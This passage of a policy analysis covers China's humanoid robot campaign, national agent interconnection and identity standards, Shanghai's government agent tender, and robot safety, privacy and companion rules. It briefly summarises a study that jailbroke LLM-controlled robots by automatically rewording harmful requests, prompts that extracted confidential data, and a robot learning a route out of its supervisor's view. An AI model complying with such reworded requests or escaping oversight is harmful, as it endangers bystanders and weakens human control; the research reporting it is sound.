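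According to MIIT's explanation of the campaign, provincial authorities and the state firms are to provide most of the funding, through special funds and government awards. The two central agencies offer preference in future policies, standards and projects. The campaign also encourages leasing and pay-per-use, which would shift some of the risk from the user to the supplier.

Xinhua's Chinese report describes the best-known target as the ability to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand (万台级规模落地能力) by the end of 2026. In English, Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) gives the target as more than 10,000 humanoids in actual use, which is a much stricter goal. Under the Chinese wording, officials could claim success if makers and users were ready for 10,000 robots, even if far fewer were in use.

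The other targets are regular deployment in "representative" settings and more than 100 high-value uses. In October, an MIIT official said that robots were being tested or used in more than 300 priority settings. That is well above 100, but it includes trials, which may fail. *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026) quotes Shao Hao, who runs the robotics lab at the phone maker Vivo, as saying that six months "is not a long time" but that a concentrated effort could help firms settle on workable designs sooner.

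### Targets and output

The city of Beijing has a target of 10,000 embodied robots by 2027. National output of humanoids alone passed that number in 2025, but this doesn't show that the city is on course, because the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, are based in Shanghai and Hangzhou.

The national production figure is also ambiguous. At a press conference on 19 October, Wei Wei of MIIT said that by the end of June China had developed over 400 humanoid models and that production exceeded 40,000 (Zhang Jiaqi, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). The Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа (2026) took the 40,000 as output for the first half of 2026 alone, but it could equally be the total up to that point.

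Market researchers' figures suggest that it is the total. Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* cites an estimate by the research firm Smart Analytics Global that AgiBot shipped about 8,400 humanoids in the first half, or 44% of the world market. That implies about 19,000 worldwide, of which more than 97% were Chinese. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot cites another research firm, Counterpoint, for 9,700 shipments and a 43.1% share, which implies about 22,500 worldwide.

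| Period | Humanoids | Who gives the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12,800 | MERICS | Chinese production |
| 2025 | 14,400 | Xinhua, in Global Times | Chinese shipments |
| First half of 2026 | About 19,000 | Smart Analytics Global (implied) | World shipments |
| First half of 2026 | About 22,500 | Counterpoint (implied) | World shipments |
| To the end of June 2026 | Over 40,000 | MIIT | Chinese production, period unclear |
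| All of 2026 | Over 100,000 | MIIT | Expected Chinese production |

Shipments in 2025 and the first half of 2026 total about 33,000 to 36,000 robots. Robots from earlier years and some unsold stock would bring the total to around 40,000. But if makers produced only about 20,000 in the first half, they would need to produce about 80,000 in the second half to reach MIIT's forecast.

Makers could reach 100,000 robots with companions and toys and almost none in factories, mainly because small consumer robots have gone into mass production. PrimeBOT, whose models start at 19,999 yuan, took its total from 5,000 to 10,000 in two weeks in the autumn. A registry in Beijing already covers more than 28,000 humanoids from over 100 firms. If it also recorded where each robot works, officials could distinguish factory robots from companions and toys.

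### What the robots do at work

At the World Robot Conference in August 2026, two robot arms sorted parcels of random size, shape and weight on their own, at up to 1,816 an hour, according to China Securities Journal. This is one of the more impressive results so far, and it didn't come from a humanoid robot. JD.com has more than 3,600 warehouses and has opened some of its logistics work to robots. The company's Zheng Xiaodan told the newspaper that speed and accuracy still need to improve.

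Humanoids mostly do simple handling. In a Shenzhen electronics factory, one lifts circuit boards from a conveyor into a testing machine. Others move boxes, sort parts or check quality in car and battery plants. The founder of UBTECH described humanoids in Chinese factories as "only half as efficient as humans". Xinhua reported in August that dust and reflections can interfere with their sensors, and that long shifts wear out parts and cause overheating.

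Sales figures also suggest that factories are not yet the main customers. When Unitree listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in August 2026, investors valued it at more than 300 billion yuan. Yet research, education and commercial or consumer uses accounted for over 80% of its robot revenue, and China Electronics News estimates the industrial share at around 10%.

### Too many similar robots

At a press conference in November 2025, the NDRC put the number of humanoid makers at around 150, and a representative warned that an overcrowded market could lead to overcapacity and less money for research. MERICS connects the warning to "involution" (内卷), the Chinese term for competition so fierce that nobody profits. There were still more than 140 makers in September 2026.

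Public money adds to the duplication. The CCID researchers give the example of elderly care, where companies each record their own data on feeding people and helping them out of bed, although these tasks hardly differ between care homes. Shanghai, Hangzhou and Suzhou are all building training and pilot sites, but a test result from one city often isn't valid in another. Even small cities now have training grounds, partly because local officials hope that robot companies will follow.

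The campaign's rules partly guard against duplication. The template counts near-identical workplaces as one, even if different companies offer them, so a province can't fill its quota with 20 near-identical warehouses. MIIT also presents shared training spaces as a way to avoid waste. CAICT expects some training grounds to fail as general sites and survive by specialising, for example in equipment or testing.

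Some duplication is defensible while nobody knows which design will win. MERICS compares the situation with electric cars, where many state-supported Chinese firms learned to build cheap vehicles and then became serious competitors abroad. This argument justifies funding different experiments, but not paying 20 sites to record the same towel task.

### Dependence on Nvidia

Most major Chinese robot makers use products from the American company Nvidia. Its Jetson modules run AI models on the robot, and its Isaac software simulates robots for training. UBTECH, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive the latest module, Jetson Thor. US export controls have not focused on such chips, but MERICS warns that this could change as the chips become more powerful. A maker that lost access would have to replace the robot's computer and much of the related software.

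Foreign firms also dominate the supply of some mechanical parts. MERICS reports that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. CCID's March 2026 study of the industry similarly describes Chinese suppliers as fairly strong in mid-range parts and weak in high-end ones.

In reply, Chinese officials and firms can point to the rest of the supply chain. China has 63% of the world's key suppliers of humanoid parts, and many makers of car and appliance parts are moving into robots. Jiangsu Leili, which began with motors for home appliances, more than doubled its sales of robot parts in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026). Those sales were still only 0.77% of its total. These gains are in motors and structural parts, so they do little to reduce the dependence on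 Nvidia. Minhang's subsidy for robot chips and the Beijing centre's software address that problem more directly, but they are recent.

### Demand that the state creates

Levi Li (2026) argues in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, for the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES, that mass production is outpacing proven demand. State programmes may hide the size of the gap. Most training grounds have about 100 robots, so 70 of them would have around 7,000, about half of all the humanoids that Chinese firms shipped in 2025. The comparison is rough, since some of these machines aren't humanoid and private companies paid for some of the sites. But a sizeable part of early demand probably came from sites that exist to improve robots, and state firms are now under instruction to provide more.

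Company accounts are the best evidence against this criticism. Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and AgiBot's revenue was close to 2 billion in the first half alone. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that the industry had at first relied on demonstration orders and policy-backed pilots and was now growing through real commercial use. He may be right about shops and entertainment. But universities and laboratories are also important customers, and many of them spend public money, so it is unclear from the accounts alone how much demand would remain without the state.

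The industry would have a stronger case if factories bought a second batch of robots without a subsidy or a quota. The campaign could produce such evidence, because its sites must measure economic value. But the provinces and state firms that select the sites hope for favourable treatment, so they have a reason to report success.

### Jobs

Officials justify the programme partly by pointing to work that is dangerous or hard to staff. In 2026, Chongqing's economic commission asked firms for ways to use robots in "dangerous, dirty, demanding" jobs. This is a reasonable aim given China's shrinking workforce and rising wages. But CAICT found that 86% of the training grounds include manufacturing tasks, while only about 25% include hazardous or emergency work, which is expensive to simulate and risky to record.

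MERICS cites estimates that robots could replace at least 70% of China's manufacturing jobs, and several studies predicting that AI will destroy jobs faster than it creates them. It considers China's nearly 300 million migrant workers especially vulnerable because they often have insecure jobs and little social protection. In August 2025 the NDRC published a policy article urging readers to think of AI as "empowerment" rather than "substitution". This slogan does not itself protect workers, although MERICS sees signs in the Five-Year Plan that the government is paying more attention to job losses.

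Humanoids are still too expensive to replace many workers. Guotai Securities calculates that a humanoid replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year would pay for itself in two years if it cost 160,000 yuan, but the average price is 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. A robot that works at half a person's speed would have to cost 80,000 yuan to pay for itself in the same time, unless it also worked a second shift. For now, the millions of ordinary industrial robots matter much more for employment, but humanoid prices are falling and the calculation could change quickly.

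In the battery test described in the campaign's template, a robot would protect workers from electric arcs but also leave the test station without any workers. The form has columns for the technical requirements, the type of robot and the number deployed, but none for the people who used to do the job. The campaign's reports may therefore not show whether these people moved to safer work or lost their jobs.

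## State programmes for agents and multi-agent systems

Local governments can subsidise the factories, parts and training grounds that robots need. Software agents need very little of this, so the state promotes them mainly through research grants, adoption targets, shared technical standards and government purchases. This costs less than the robot programme, but the results are harder to judge. Counting agents is less informative than counting robots, because an "agent" may be anything from a chatbot with access to a calendar to a program that runs a purchasing department.

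### Research grants

Much of the collective-intelligence work in the 2017 AI plan was theoretical and suited universities, which the state usually supports through competitive grants. One call for proposals came in January 2025 from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds basic research, under a major programme on "explainable, generalizable" AI. According to Hannas and colleagues, the foundation wanted researchers to:

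- explore learning that resembles human cognition
- make systems more intelligent through agents that perceive actively, interact, learn by themselves and keep updating their models
- solve the interactive decision-making problems of embodied agents in complex physical environments

Only the second and third tasks come close to the 2017 heading, and they concern interacting machines rather than people cooperating online. Hannas and colleagues give no budget for the call, so the call is evidence of what the foundation wanted but not of how much it would spend.

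### Adoption targets

The State Council's AI Plus adoption targets, 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, combine agents with smart devices, so officials could meet the targets without much use of agents.

Chongqing, a municipality of about 30 million people in south-west China, adopted the 90% figure as its own goal for 2030 in its AI plan of July 2026, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*. The plan's table of indicators gives no 2025 level of adoption, and the plan does not specify whether the goal means 90% of people, households or firms. Elsewhere, it lists AI phones, computers, glasses and watches as smart terminals. The city could therefore arguably meet the goal if 90% of residents owned an AI phone, even if almost nobody used an agent.

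The adoption target is also only "anticipatory". Two of Chongqing's thirteen indicators are binding, and both concern content. Illegal information may make up no more than 5% of training data, and at least 90% of what models generate must pass a compliance check.

*Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), issued by MIIT and seven other agencies, sets targets of 1,000 "high-level industrial intelligent agents", 100 industrial datasets and 500 typical uses by 2027. The agencies want research on how industrial agents plan tasks and coordinate with one another, and they support app stores for agents. They encourage central state firms to go first, a much softer approach than the quotas and deadlines of the June 2026 robot campaign.

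The number of agents shows little about their value, because a program that schedules production for a whole steelworks and one that answers questions about a manual could each count as one agent. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that agents serving key industries received more than 2,000 digital identity codes at a single conference in Beijing. The goal of 1,000 "high-level" agents will therefore be demanding only if officials interpret that term strictly.

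### How one agent finds and calls another

The identity codes belong to the most distinctive part of the programme, a national standard for connecting agents. Two companies' agents usually can't work together unless engineers build a link between them. On 26 June 2026 China's standards authorities announced a seven-part series, GB/Z 185-2026, to solve this problem. GB/Z marks a "guiding technical document", a type of standard that the authorities issue while an industry is still forming a consensus. *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), a bulletin from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives the English name of the protocol in the series as Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP).

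The China Electronics Standardization Institute led the drafting of China's first set of national standards for connecting agents. Its deputy head, Fan Kefeng, explained the parts in a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *大陸發布首套智能體互聯國家標準 擬建立Agent「數位身分證」* (2026). The identity parts cover "who am I", the description part covers "what can I do", and the discovery part matches supply with demand. The last two parts set rules for working together and using tools.

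*ACPs* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, gives the example of a business traveller who asks a personal agent to arrange dinner at a local restaurant by 7 pm. (In that proposal, AIP stands for Agent Interaction Protocol, a different protocol.) Under the national standard, as MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) outlines it, the booking would go roughly as follows.

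1. **Registration.** Before any of this, the company behind a restaurant-booking agent applies to a registration service. The service verifies the agent, opens an account for it, allocates a code that no other agent has, and issues credentials.
2. **Description.** The company publishes a standard description of what its agent can do, and updates it when the agent changes.
3. **Discovery.** The traveller's agent sends its requirements to a discovery service, which compares them with the published descriptions and returns suitable agents.
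4. **Authentication.** The two agents check each other's credentials before they exchange anything else. The result also determines what each may access.
5. **Interaction.** The agents exchange messages one to one, in a group, or in a mixture of the two. In the example, the traveller's agent forms a temporary group of four agents, for restaurant information, recommendations, booking and travel.
6. **Tool use.** Each agent calls the outside tools it needs in a common data format. The booking agent might call a restaurant's reservation system.

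The traveller then chooses from a shortlist, the booking agent confirms the table, and the personal agent sends the traveller the route. The Westlake researchers would call this a top-down system, although the standard also allows agents to interact as peers.

If the booking agent started taking deposits for tables that do not exist, the registration service could suspend it or revoke its credentials. Other agents should then refuse to deal with it at step 4. But someone has to notice the fraud first, because authentication only shows which agent is calling. In the earlier example of four robots in a ring, the jammed robot would have passed an identity check in every round while it pulled the others off course.

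### What the state gains from a common standard

Zhu Meina, an official at the standards authority, listed three problems that the series should solve: agents that cannot work together, weak identification and tracing, and companies' duplicated spending on development. The first and third are ordinary reasons for any technical standard, but solving the second gives officials a new means of oversight and control. If agents must register before others will deal with them, whoever runs the registration services can find out how many agents exist and what they do, and can cut off an agent's access without its maker's help.

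Foreign protocols already serve some of the same purposes. The best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the American company Anthropic introduced to connect models with tools, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), for agents inside companies. MIIT considers them insufficient, partly because there is no international consensus on any of them. Liu and colleagues criticise each for covering only part of the problem, and fault the Agent Network Protocol, by the independent Chinese researcher Chang Gaowei, for lacking ways to authenticate and manage agents. Yet they would accept MCP and A2A as components of their own design. They seem to object less to how the foreign protocols carry messages than to the lack of a managed registry around them.

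Liu and colleagues propose a tree of registration servers under one root server, with a compliance review at registration. They suggest telecom carriers or other highly trusted organisations as operators. They also expect networks of agents to weaken today's big platforms and make the internet flatter. Both could happen, but a single root registry would move power from the platforms to the registry's operator rather than spread it among users. This is a university proposal, and the national standard may distribute registration differently. Under the standard, the registration services allocate the codes centrally, so it matters which companies or agencies run them.

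Companies do not yet have to follow the series. The standards authority plans to make the identity-code standard mandatory once pilot users have tested it and given enough feedback. SESEC warns European companies that all agents operating in China may soon need a Chinese identifier, though the authority has set no date. SESEC also thinks China is highly likely to propose its protocols to international standards bodies, and Lin and Zhang report planned versions in English, Russian and Arabic.

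There is little evidence of how well the standard works in practice. 马 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, reports that a first group of pilot users, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, received approval in December 2025. (The headline counts eight documents, but the official number is seven.) Another pilot user, the business-software company Inspur Digital Enterprise, told the reporter it had confirmed that the standard works in real business settings. Inspur also helped write the standard, so a test by a company that did not would be more convincing. In their May 2026 policy on agents, the CAC, NDRC and MIIT call for companies to use the protocol.

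### Who can trace an agent to a person

An investigator can use an identity code to find an agent, but a fraud victim needs a person to sue. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system that China has built to link agents to people. Three of the paper's four authors work at public bodies that take part in the system, so they write as insiders, though they are frank about its weaknesses.

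A person first proves their identity, partly through a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry. The ministry then sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a body under the NDRC. The Center links the number to each agent the person registers. A shop can then confirm that a verified person stands behind an agent without learning who that person is. If the agent commits fraud, a legal authority has to obtain the reference number from the Center and then the name from the ministry. Each agent also gets an address, like an email address, from the organisation that runs China's .cn domain names. It is unclear whether these addresses will eventually serve as the identity codes in the national standard.

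He and colleagues call this "split-knowledge binding", because neither body alone can identify an agent's owner. They think it protects people from platforms and counterparties that might exploit their identities. They concede that the protection is organisational rather than mathematical, so a state that compels both bodies can identify anyone, but they argue that two separate demands leave a record. The split is probably weakest in police investigations, because the investigators' own ministry already holds the names and only the State Information Center is outside that ministry.

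He and colleagues would not deploy such a system in a country where courts cannot credibly restrain the authorities that trace people. They treat whether China's courts can do so as a legal question outside the scope of their paper.

An agent can create helper agents that share its connector and signing key. If one of them does harm, the signature identifies only the group, which may be enough to find the owner but doesn't show an engineer which agent went wrong. The State Information Center can also see that several agents belong to the same unnamed person and build a profile of that person.

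Registration with this system is voluntary under current law, but pressure to register will grow if more online services require proof of registration. The builders planned to launch it publicly in the third quarter of 2026. He and colleagues wrote before the launch and report no data from real use.

### Shanghai buys agents for its officials

The state also buys agents. In the technical requirements for one tender, Shanghai sets a price ceiling of 65,982,500 yuan for work that runs to the end of 2027, though the final contract may cost less. The money would pay for software that officials in at least 20 departments can use. The ceiling is within the range that CAICT gives for building one large robot training ground.

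The contractor has to build 16 types of shared agent, with five extensions, and eight types of shared knowledge base, with seven extensions. It also has to build a "cockpit" (智能体驾驶舱) where staff create, test and monitor agents. The system runs on the city's existing model platform and government cloud. The contractor must follow "XC" rules, which favour domestic technology, and the hardware layer uses Chinese-made servers. The city wants to extend the system to its 16 districts one or two years after completion.

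Suppose an official needs to answer a resident's question about a permit. The software classifies the request and extracts the relevant names, actions and conditions. It compares the task with a library of what each agent can do, selects one or more agents, and coordinates them if there are several. It then chooses tools, such as a document search. Before an agent uses a critical tool, the official sees a notice on the screen, and the system counts these human interventions. The entry for this function does not specify whether the agent must wait for the official's answer, and the official has no control over the tool's use if the agent can proceed without one.

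Before an agent goes into use, staff can set pass marks for speed or accuracy. They can also have AI models grade its answers and settle the grade by vote. Testing this way takes little effort, but models that tend to miss the same errors may all approve the same wrong answer.

The accuracy targets are modest. At least 80% of the content in the knowledge bases must be correct, and the software must pick the right agent at least 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent and either can spoil an answer, the contractor could meet both targets with software that gets 36% of requests wrong. The battery-testing robot in the June campaign's template must succeed 99% of the time. A wrong answer about a permit is less dangerous than a robot's mistake with a live connector, but the resident may be unable to tell that it is wrong.

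The targets for use are also low. The city wants at least 10,000 users and 40,000 uses a month, or about four uses per person. Each user should enter at least 20 tokens a day on average, which is about one short sentence. The target for cooperation between several agents is simply "achieved" (实现), with no test of whether a team of agents does better than one. The remaining targets cover matters such as response times, numbers of files and how busy the processors are, but none measures whether residents get correct answers or get them sooner.

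Shanghai's cockpit will have its own library of agent capabilities and its own scheduler, which do much the same job as the description and discovery parts of the national standard. If the contractor doesn't follow the standard, agents from the 16 districts or other cities may need extra work to join, the kind of duplication the standard should prevent.

### Simulated societies and public security

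Some officials want agents to help govern society as well as answer questions. Hannas and colleagues report that the Chinese government formally launched a "large social simulator" in Wuhan to achieve general AI while "optimizing" production and social interaction. They do not describe how it works, who uses it or what it has predicted, so the launch is evidence of the government's ambition but does not show that the simulator works.

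In its plan, Chongqing calls for research on social simulations that cover very large areas and very long periods and contain clusters of agents. The city also plans a platform that would project population trends, help allocate resources, and support decisions in fields such as housing, public security and health care.

In these simulations, software agents typically represent residents. Officials could close a simulated clinic, for example, and see where the agents go instead. The result is useful only if the agents behave as the residents would. Researchers could test this by simulating a past clinic closure and comparing the result with hospital records. Without such tests, officials might mistake the designers' assumptions for the public's likely reactions.

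Chongqing's planners write of a system in which "biological people, digital humans and robots" (生物人—数字人—机器人) evolve together, "digital humans" being computer-generated characters. The phrase describes the research programme of the city's institute for general AI, not a plan for mixed patrols of police officers, avatars and robots. The listed applications include emergency response, medicine, education and transport.

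The section on public security mostly covers analysis software. It calls for assistants for law-enforcement staff, a platform that monitors public order, automatic patrols for unusual events, and software that checks evidence. The most sensitive item is risk analysis of "key individuals" (重点人员), the Chinese authorities' term for people they single out for special attention. The city also plans datasets of criminal and civil cases. Robots appear elsewhere in the plan, for instance in tunnels and street cleaning. The city intends to develop all of these uses, but the plan does not show that the police already have them.

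The city would be the first to check such systems. It promises strict entry rules and continuing supervision for high-risk uses, ethics reviews, a "regulatory sandbox" in which developers can try systems under supervision, and limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents. These measures are sensible, but the city government is also promoting the technology. One of its planned platforms, which would test agents and certify their grade, belongs to the same cluster of institutions that is supposed to develop them.

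The city also invites the public, the media and experts to take part in making the rules. They could do more if the city published how often its software wrongly marks someone as a risk, but the plan does not require this. Neither of the two binding indicators would reveal such errors, because both measure whether content is legal. The plan also does not require anyone to tell residents that they have been labelled a risk, so those labelled wrongly would have to find out for themselves.

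## Rules for robots: safety, privacy, companionship and liability

A faulty robot can injure people, so the official phrase "safe and controllable" (安全可控) has to cover force, balance and braking as well as data. Chinese authorities published five main texts on robot safety and ethics in 2026, but none of them binds robot makers yet. The closest to a binding rule is a set of nine mandatory standards that MIIT proposed on 2 December, when it was still consulting on whether to write them. If a humanoid robot injures someone today, a Chinese court has to rely on general law on products, injuries and personal data.

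### What "safe and controllable" asks of one robot

The fullest official answer is in TC260's *工业具身智能安全标准化研究* (2026), a research report on embodied systems in industry. TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The drafters divide safety into four properties, which for a robot that carries boxes in a warehouse would come to roughly this:

- Physical safety: the robot doesn't strike or crush people, or drop things on them. It needs limits on force and range of movement, an emergency stop, and fault detection that switches it to a safe mode.
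- Network security: outsiders cannot read or change the sensor data, the commands or the model.
- Control: the robot keeps to its path, or recovers, when somebody bumps it, a joint wears out or an attacker interferes.
- Trustworthy decisions: the model stays reliable over long periods and resists manipulation, and engineers can check which version is running and why it produced a given movement.

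A robot can have three of these properties and still be dangerous. Good brakes and a secure network will not protect a kneeling worker if the model classifies her as a box. The TC260 drafters also doubt that older protections such as fences and stop buttons are enough. These suit machines with predictable movements, but a robot that suddenly speeds up for reasons nobody understands may hit someone before either can prevent it.

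The drafters' other examples include a route planner that accepts collisions with shelves because its designers set its training reward badly, and a fleet of laser-guided vehicles that all lose track of their position when the air fills with dust. These are scenarios the drafters thought plausible, not a count of actual accidents.

MOST addressed the "controllable" half in its ethics guidelines for robot research, published on 30 November 2026. According to IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, a Chinese technology news report, developers should keep every robot under effective human supervision and authorisation. People must be able to take over from the robot, and to pause, adjust or end what it is doing. The ministry wants the strictness of supervision to depend on how autonomous the robot is.

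Extra guidance applies to robots that keep learning. Their developers should specify which decisions the machine makes and which a person makes, and when a person has to confirm. Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* adds that developers must monitor how the learning affects oversight. For example, a warehouse robot might learn a shorter route through small changes that each look harmless. If the route takes it out of the supervisor's view, the supervisor could be unable to stop it in time.

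MOST also defined embodied intelligence, which the Five-Year Plan does not. The ministry describes it as AI combined with a physical entity, which perceives the real environment and its own state, makes decisions and acts. This wording excludes a character in a simulation.

### Five texts and their force

| Date in 2026 | Text | Issuer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Standard system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence | Technical committee under MIIT | Framework for standards to come |
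| March | Report on industrial embodied systems | TC260 | Research |
| 25 August | Guideline for a humanoid standard system | MIIT | Draft for comment |
| 30 November | Ethics guidelines for research on intelligent robots | MOST | Final, for reference |
| 2 December | Nine mandatory humanoid standards, one of them on ethics | MIIT | Proposal to begin the projects |

The February system sets out standards that committees still have to write. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) reports that more than 120 research institutions, companies and users worked on it. Safety and ethics form one of its six parts and are supposed to apply throughout a robot's life.

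TC260's March report found no policy specifically on the safety of industrial embodied intelligence. China had one mandatory standard on AI security, which covered the labelling of AI-generated content, and twelve recommended ones. The robot standards listed in the report, including those on the safe use of industrial robots and the information security of service robots, are also recommended rather than mandatory. The report proposes eight new standards, on subjects from network protection to how people and robots interact.

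In its August draft, MIIT set a goal of at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies promoting and applying them. The goal is less ambitious than it sounds, because MIIT counted more than 100 humanoid standards already in preparation in China and abroad. The goal also doesn't specify how many should be mandatory. *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (Tang, 2026) reported in July that MIIT was seeking comments on industry standards specifically for humanoids in electrical substations, where wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points.

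MOST published its November guidelines for the "reference" of research institutions and researchers, according to People's Daily, so departing from them is not illegal. They could still gain some force through ethics committees, which organisations doing AI research in ethically sensitive fields must set up under measures that MOST and nine other departments issued in 2023. A committee can suspend or end a project, and it normally checks approved projects at least once a year, according to People's Daily Online. In April 2026 MIIT and nine other departments added a pilot guideline on ethics review for AI, which *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) describes as a framework for trustworthy AI. A committee that adopted MOST's robot guidelines as its checklist could stop a project for not following them. But the committee usually belongs to the organisation whose project it is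 reviewing, and a company may not want to stop its own product.

TC260 issued general guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications in May. World Internet Conference (2026) quotes a description of them as a "principle-based and reference technical document".

The December proposal could eventually bind everyone who sells humanoids in China. In a short notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), MIIT invites comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to approve nine projects to write mandatory standards, including ones on ethics, electrical safety and mechanical safety. The ethics standard is still a planned project, as the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk reports, though some news reports called it a draft. The Russian site 72news.ru, citing the news agency RIA Novosti, reports that MIIT has allotted 18 months to each standard. If work starts in January 2027, the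 drafters would finish around the middle of 2028, and makers would probably get some time to adapt after that. At current rates of production, they may have sold several hundred thousand humanoids by then.

The notice does not mention a penalty, so any penalty would come from general law. The Product Quality Law provides for confiscation of goods that fail a mandatory standard and a fine of one to three times their value. A maker that sold 100 substandard humanoids at 300,000 yuan each could therefore face a fine of 30 to 90 million yuan, a serious sum for most of China's roughly 140 humanoid makers.

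### What has gone wrong so far

Evidence about injuries comes mostly from older kinds of robots. *Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) cites several reports of more industrial injuries after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. In one of the larger comparisons, published in 2020, the American newsroom Reveal used Amazon's internal safety records from about 150 warehouses for 2016 to 2019 and found that serious injuries were roughly 50% more common in warehouses with robots. The robots mostly carried shelves inside areas closed to workers, so collisions are an unlikely explanation. Workers had to pick faster once the robots brought the goods to them. If pace was the cause, TC260's four safety properties would not have prevented the injuries, because every robot could have worked as designed.

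A newer risk is that a robot controlled by a language model can be made to carry out harmful instructions. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and four colleagues tested a self-driving model, a wheeled research robot and Unitree's Go2 robot dog, all of which interpret commands with a language model. They drew up harmful tasks for each system and had a program reword the requests until the system complied. The method often succeeded on every task. The researchers already had permission to give the robots commands, so the experiment is evidence about misuse by people who can talk to a robot, such as customers or visitors. Perlo and colleagues expect the risk to grow with models that turn images directly into movements, because a misleading object or sign in the room might then work like an instruction.

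An outsider may also be able to take over a robot without talking to it. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up function of several Unitree models, including two humanoids. Someone nearby could have gained full control of a robot, which could then have infected others within range. Unitree said soon afterwards that it had fixed most of the problems. China already had a recommended standard on the information security of service robots, but it did not prevent the flaw.

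A robot can also cause damage unintentionally. Most of the language models that Artificial Analysis tested broke a simulated dish despite a warning that it was fragile, and a home robot that handles dishes this badly may also injure a child's hand.

### Privacy around a machine that moves

Unlike a security camera, a humanoid can follow people from room to room, and in a home it will do so during illness, arguments and baths. According to Xinhua, the planned ethics standard would require makers to obtain informed consent, protect private settings automatically, encrypt biometric data and delete data within set time limits. When a robot is scrapped, its data would have to be destroyed so that nobody can recover it.

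Automatic protection in private settings is hard to provide because a robot normally needs its camera to detect that it has entered a bathroom and should switch the camera off. If it sends the image to a remote server to be classified, it has already breached privacy. The drafters could solve the problem by requiring the robot to make this decision on board and discard the image immediately.

Consent has a similar gap, because the buyer can agree to the terms but cannot agree for the cleaner or the visiting grandchild. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun make the same point about workplaces in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）* (Chen Wenhao, Yuan Shuyi and Li Shi, 2026), arguing that owning the robot and the building does not give a customer the right to decide what happens to the personal information of people in the robot's pictures. The lawyers also warn that a supplier that promises not to store data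 may still see images and device status in real time. A supplier usually needs only the robot's model, an error code and a time stamp to diagnose a fault.

Companies, however, are under commercial pressure to use what robots record, because robot data is scarce, the state wants far more of it, and robots already working in homes and factories could supply it cheaply. The Han Kun lawyers insist that permission to service a robot does not include permission to train a general model on what it records. The Personal Information Protection Law already applies to robots, and regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover for a serious violation. It therefore offers stronger protection today than anything in the new robot texts.

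Factory recordings can also harm workers. A TC260 document describes a case in which an attacker studies leaked footage of employees' habits to work out whom to deceive and how. Perlo and colleagues note that researchers have already used simple prompts to make commercial robots disclose their manufacturers' confidential information.

### Companions that may not encourage attachment

In June 2026 UBTECH introduced lifelike, silicone-skinned companion robots that can reproduce and recognise more than 20 emotional expressions and states. Premium versions cost about $137,000, according to Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026), so very few people will own one soon. MIIT's proposal is mainly about the cheaper machines that may follow.

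Under the planned standard, a robot would have to keep reminding users that it is a robot and have a single control that turns off its emotional mode. Users would have to actively confirm intimate physical contact. Makers would have to limit "excessive" emotional companionship and could not induce dependence. Eastern Eye reports that MIIT does not want basic companionship put behind a paywall.

Under MOST's guidelines, developers of companion robots should assess how attached users may become and how hard they may find it to leave, and should build in a way to end the relationship. Developers may not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment.

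This last requirement is probably the most enforceable idea about attachment in either text. An inspector cannot easily measure "excessive" companionship, but can ask for the training objective and the figures managers use to judge the product. A company could get round the rule by training for "satisfaction", which may rise with attachment, but an inspector would still have a document to question. The off switch and the reminders are even easier to test, although they won't do much for a user who never wants to switch the robot off.

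Chinese regulators have moved faster on companion software. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. According to a summary in the Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao, providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors, and have a person take over when a user explicitly talks of suicide. Providers could not simulate an elderly user's relatives. By July 2026 Chinese rules barred minors from virtual romance in companion apps, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed intimate role-play from some services. The CAC's draft covered "products or services", so the software rules may also apply to a talking companion robot if the final text kept that wording.

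The rules are hard to apply in care homes. An elderly man who talks to a robot for three hours a day may be dependent on it or may have nobody else to talk to, and neither ministry's text offers a way to tell the difference. The rule on confirming physical contact is also unclear for a robot that lifts people out of bed. If each lift counts as intimate contact, the robot will have to ask several times a day, and a person with dementia may be unable to answer. If one confirmation at set-up is enough, the rule offers little protection. The drafters could avoid much of this by writing separate rules for nursing and for affection.

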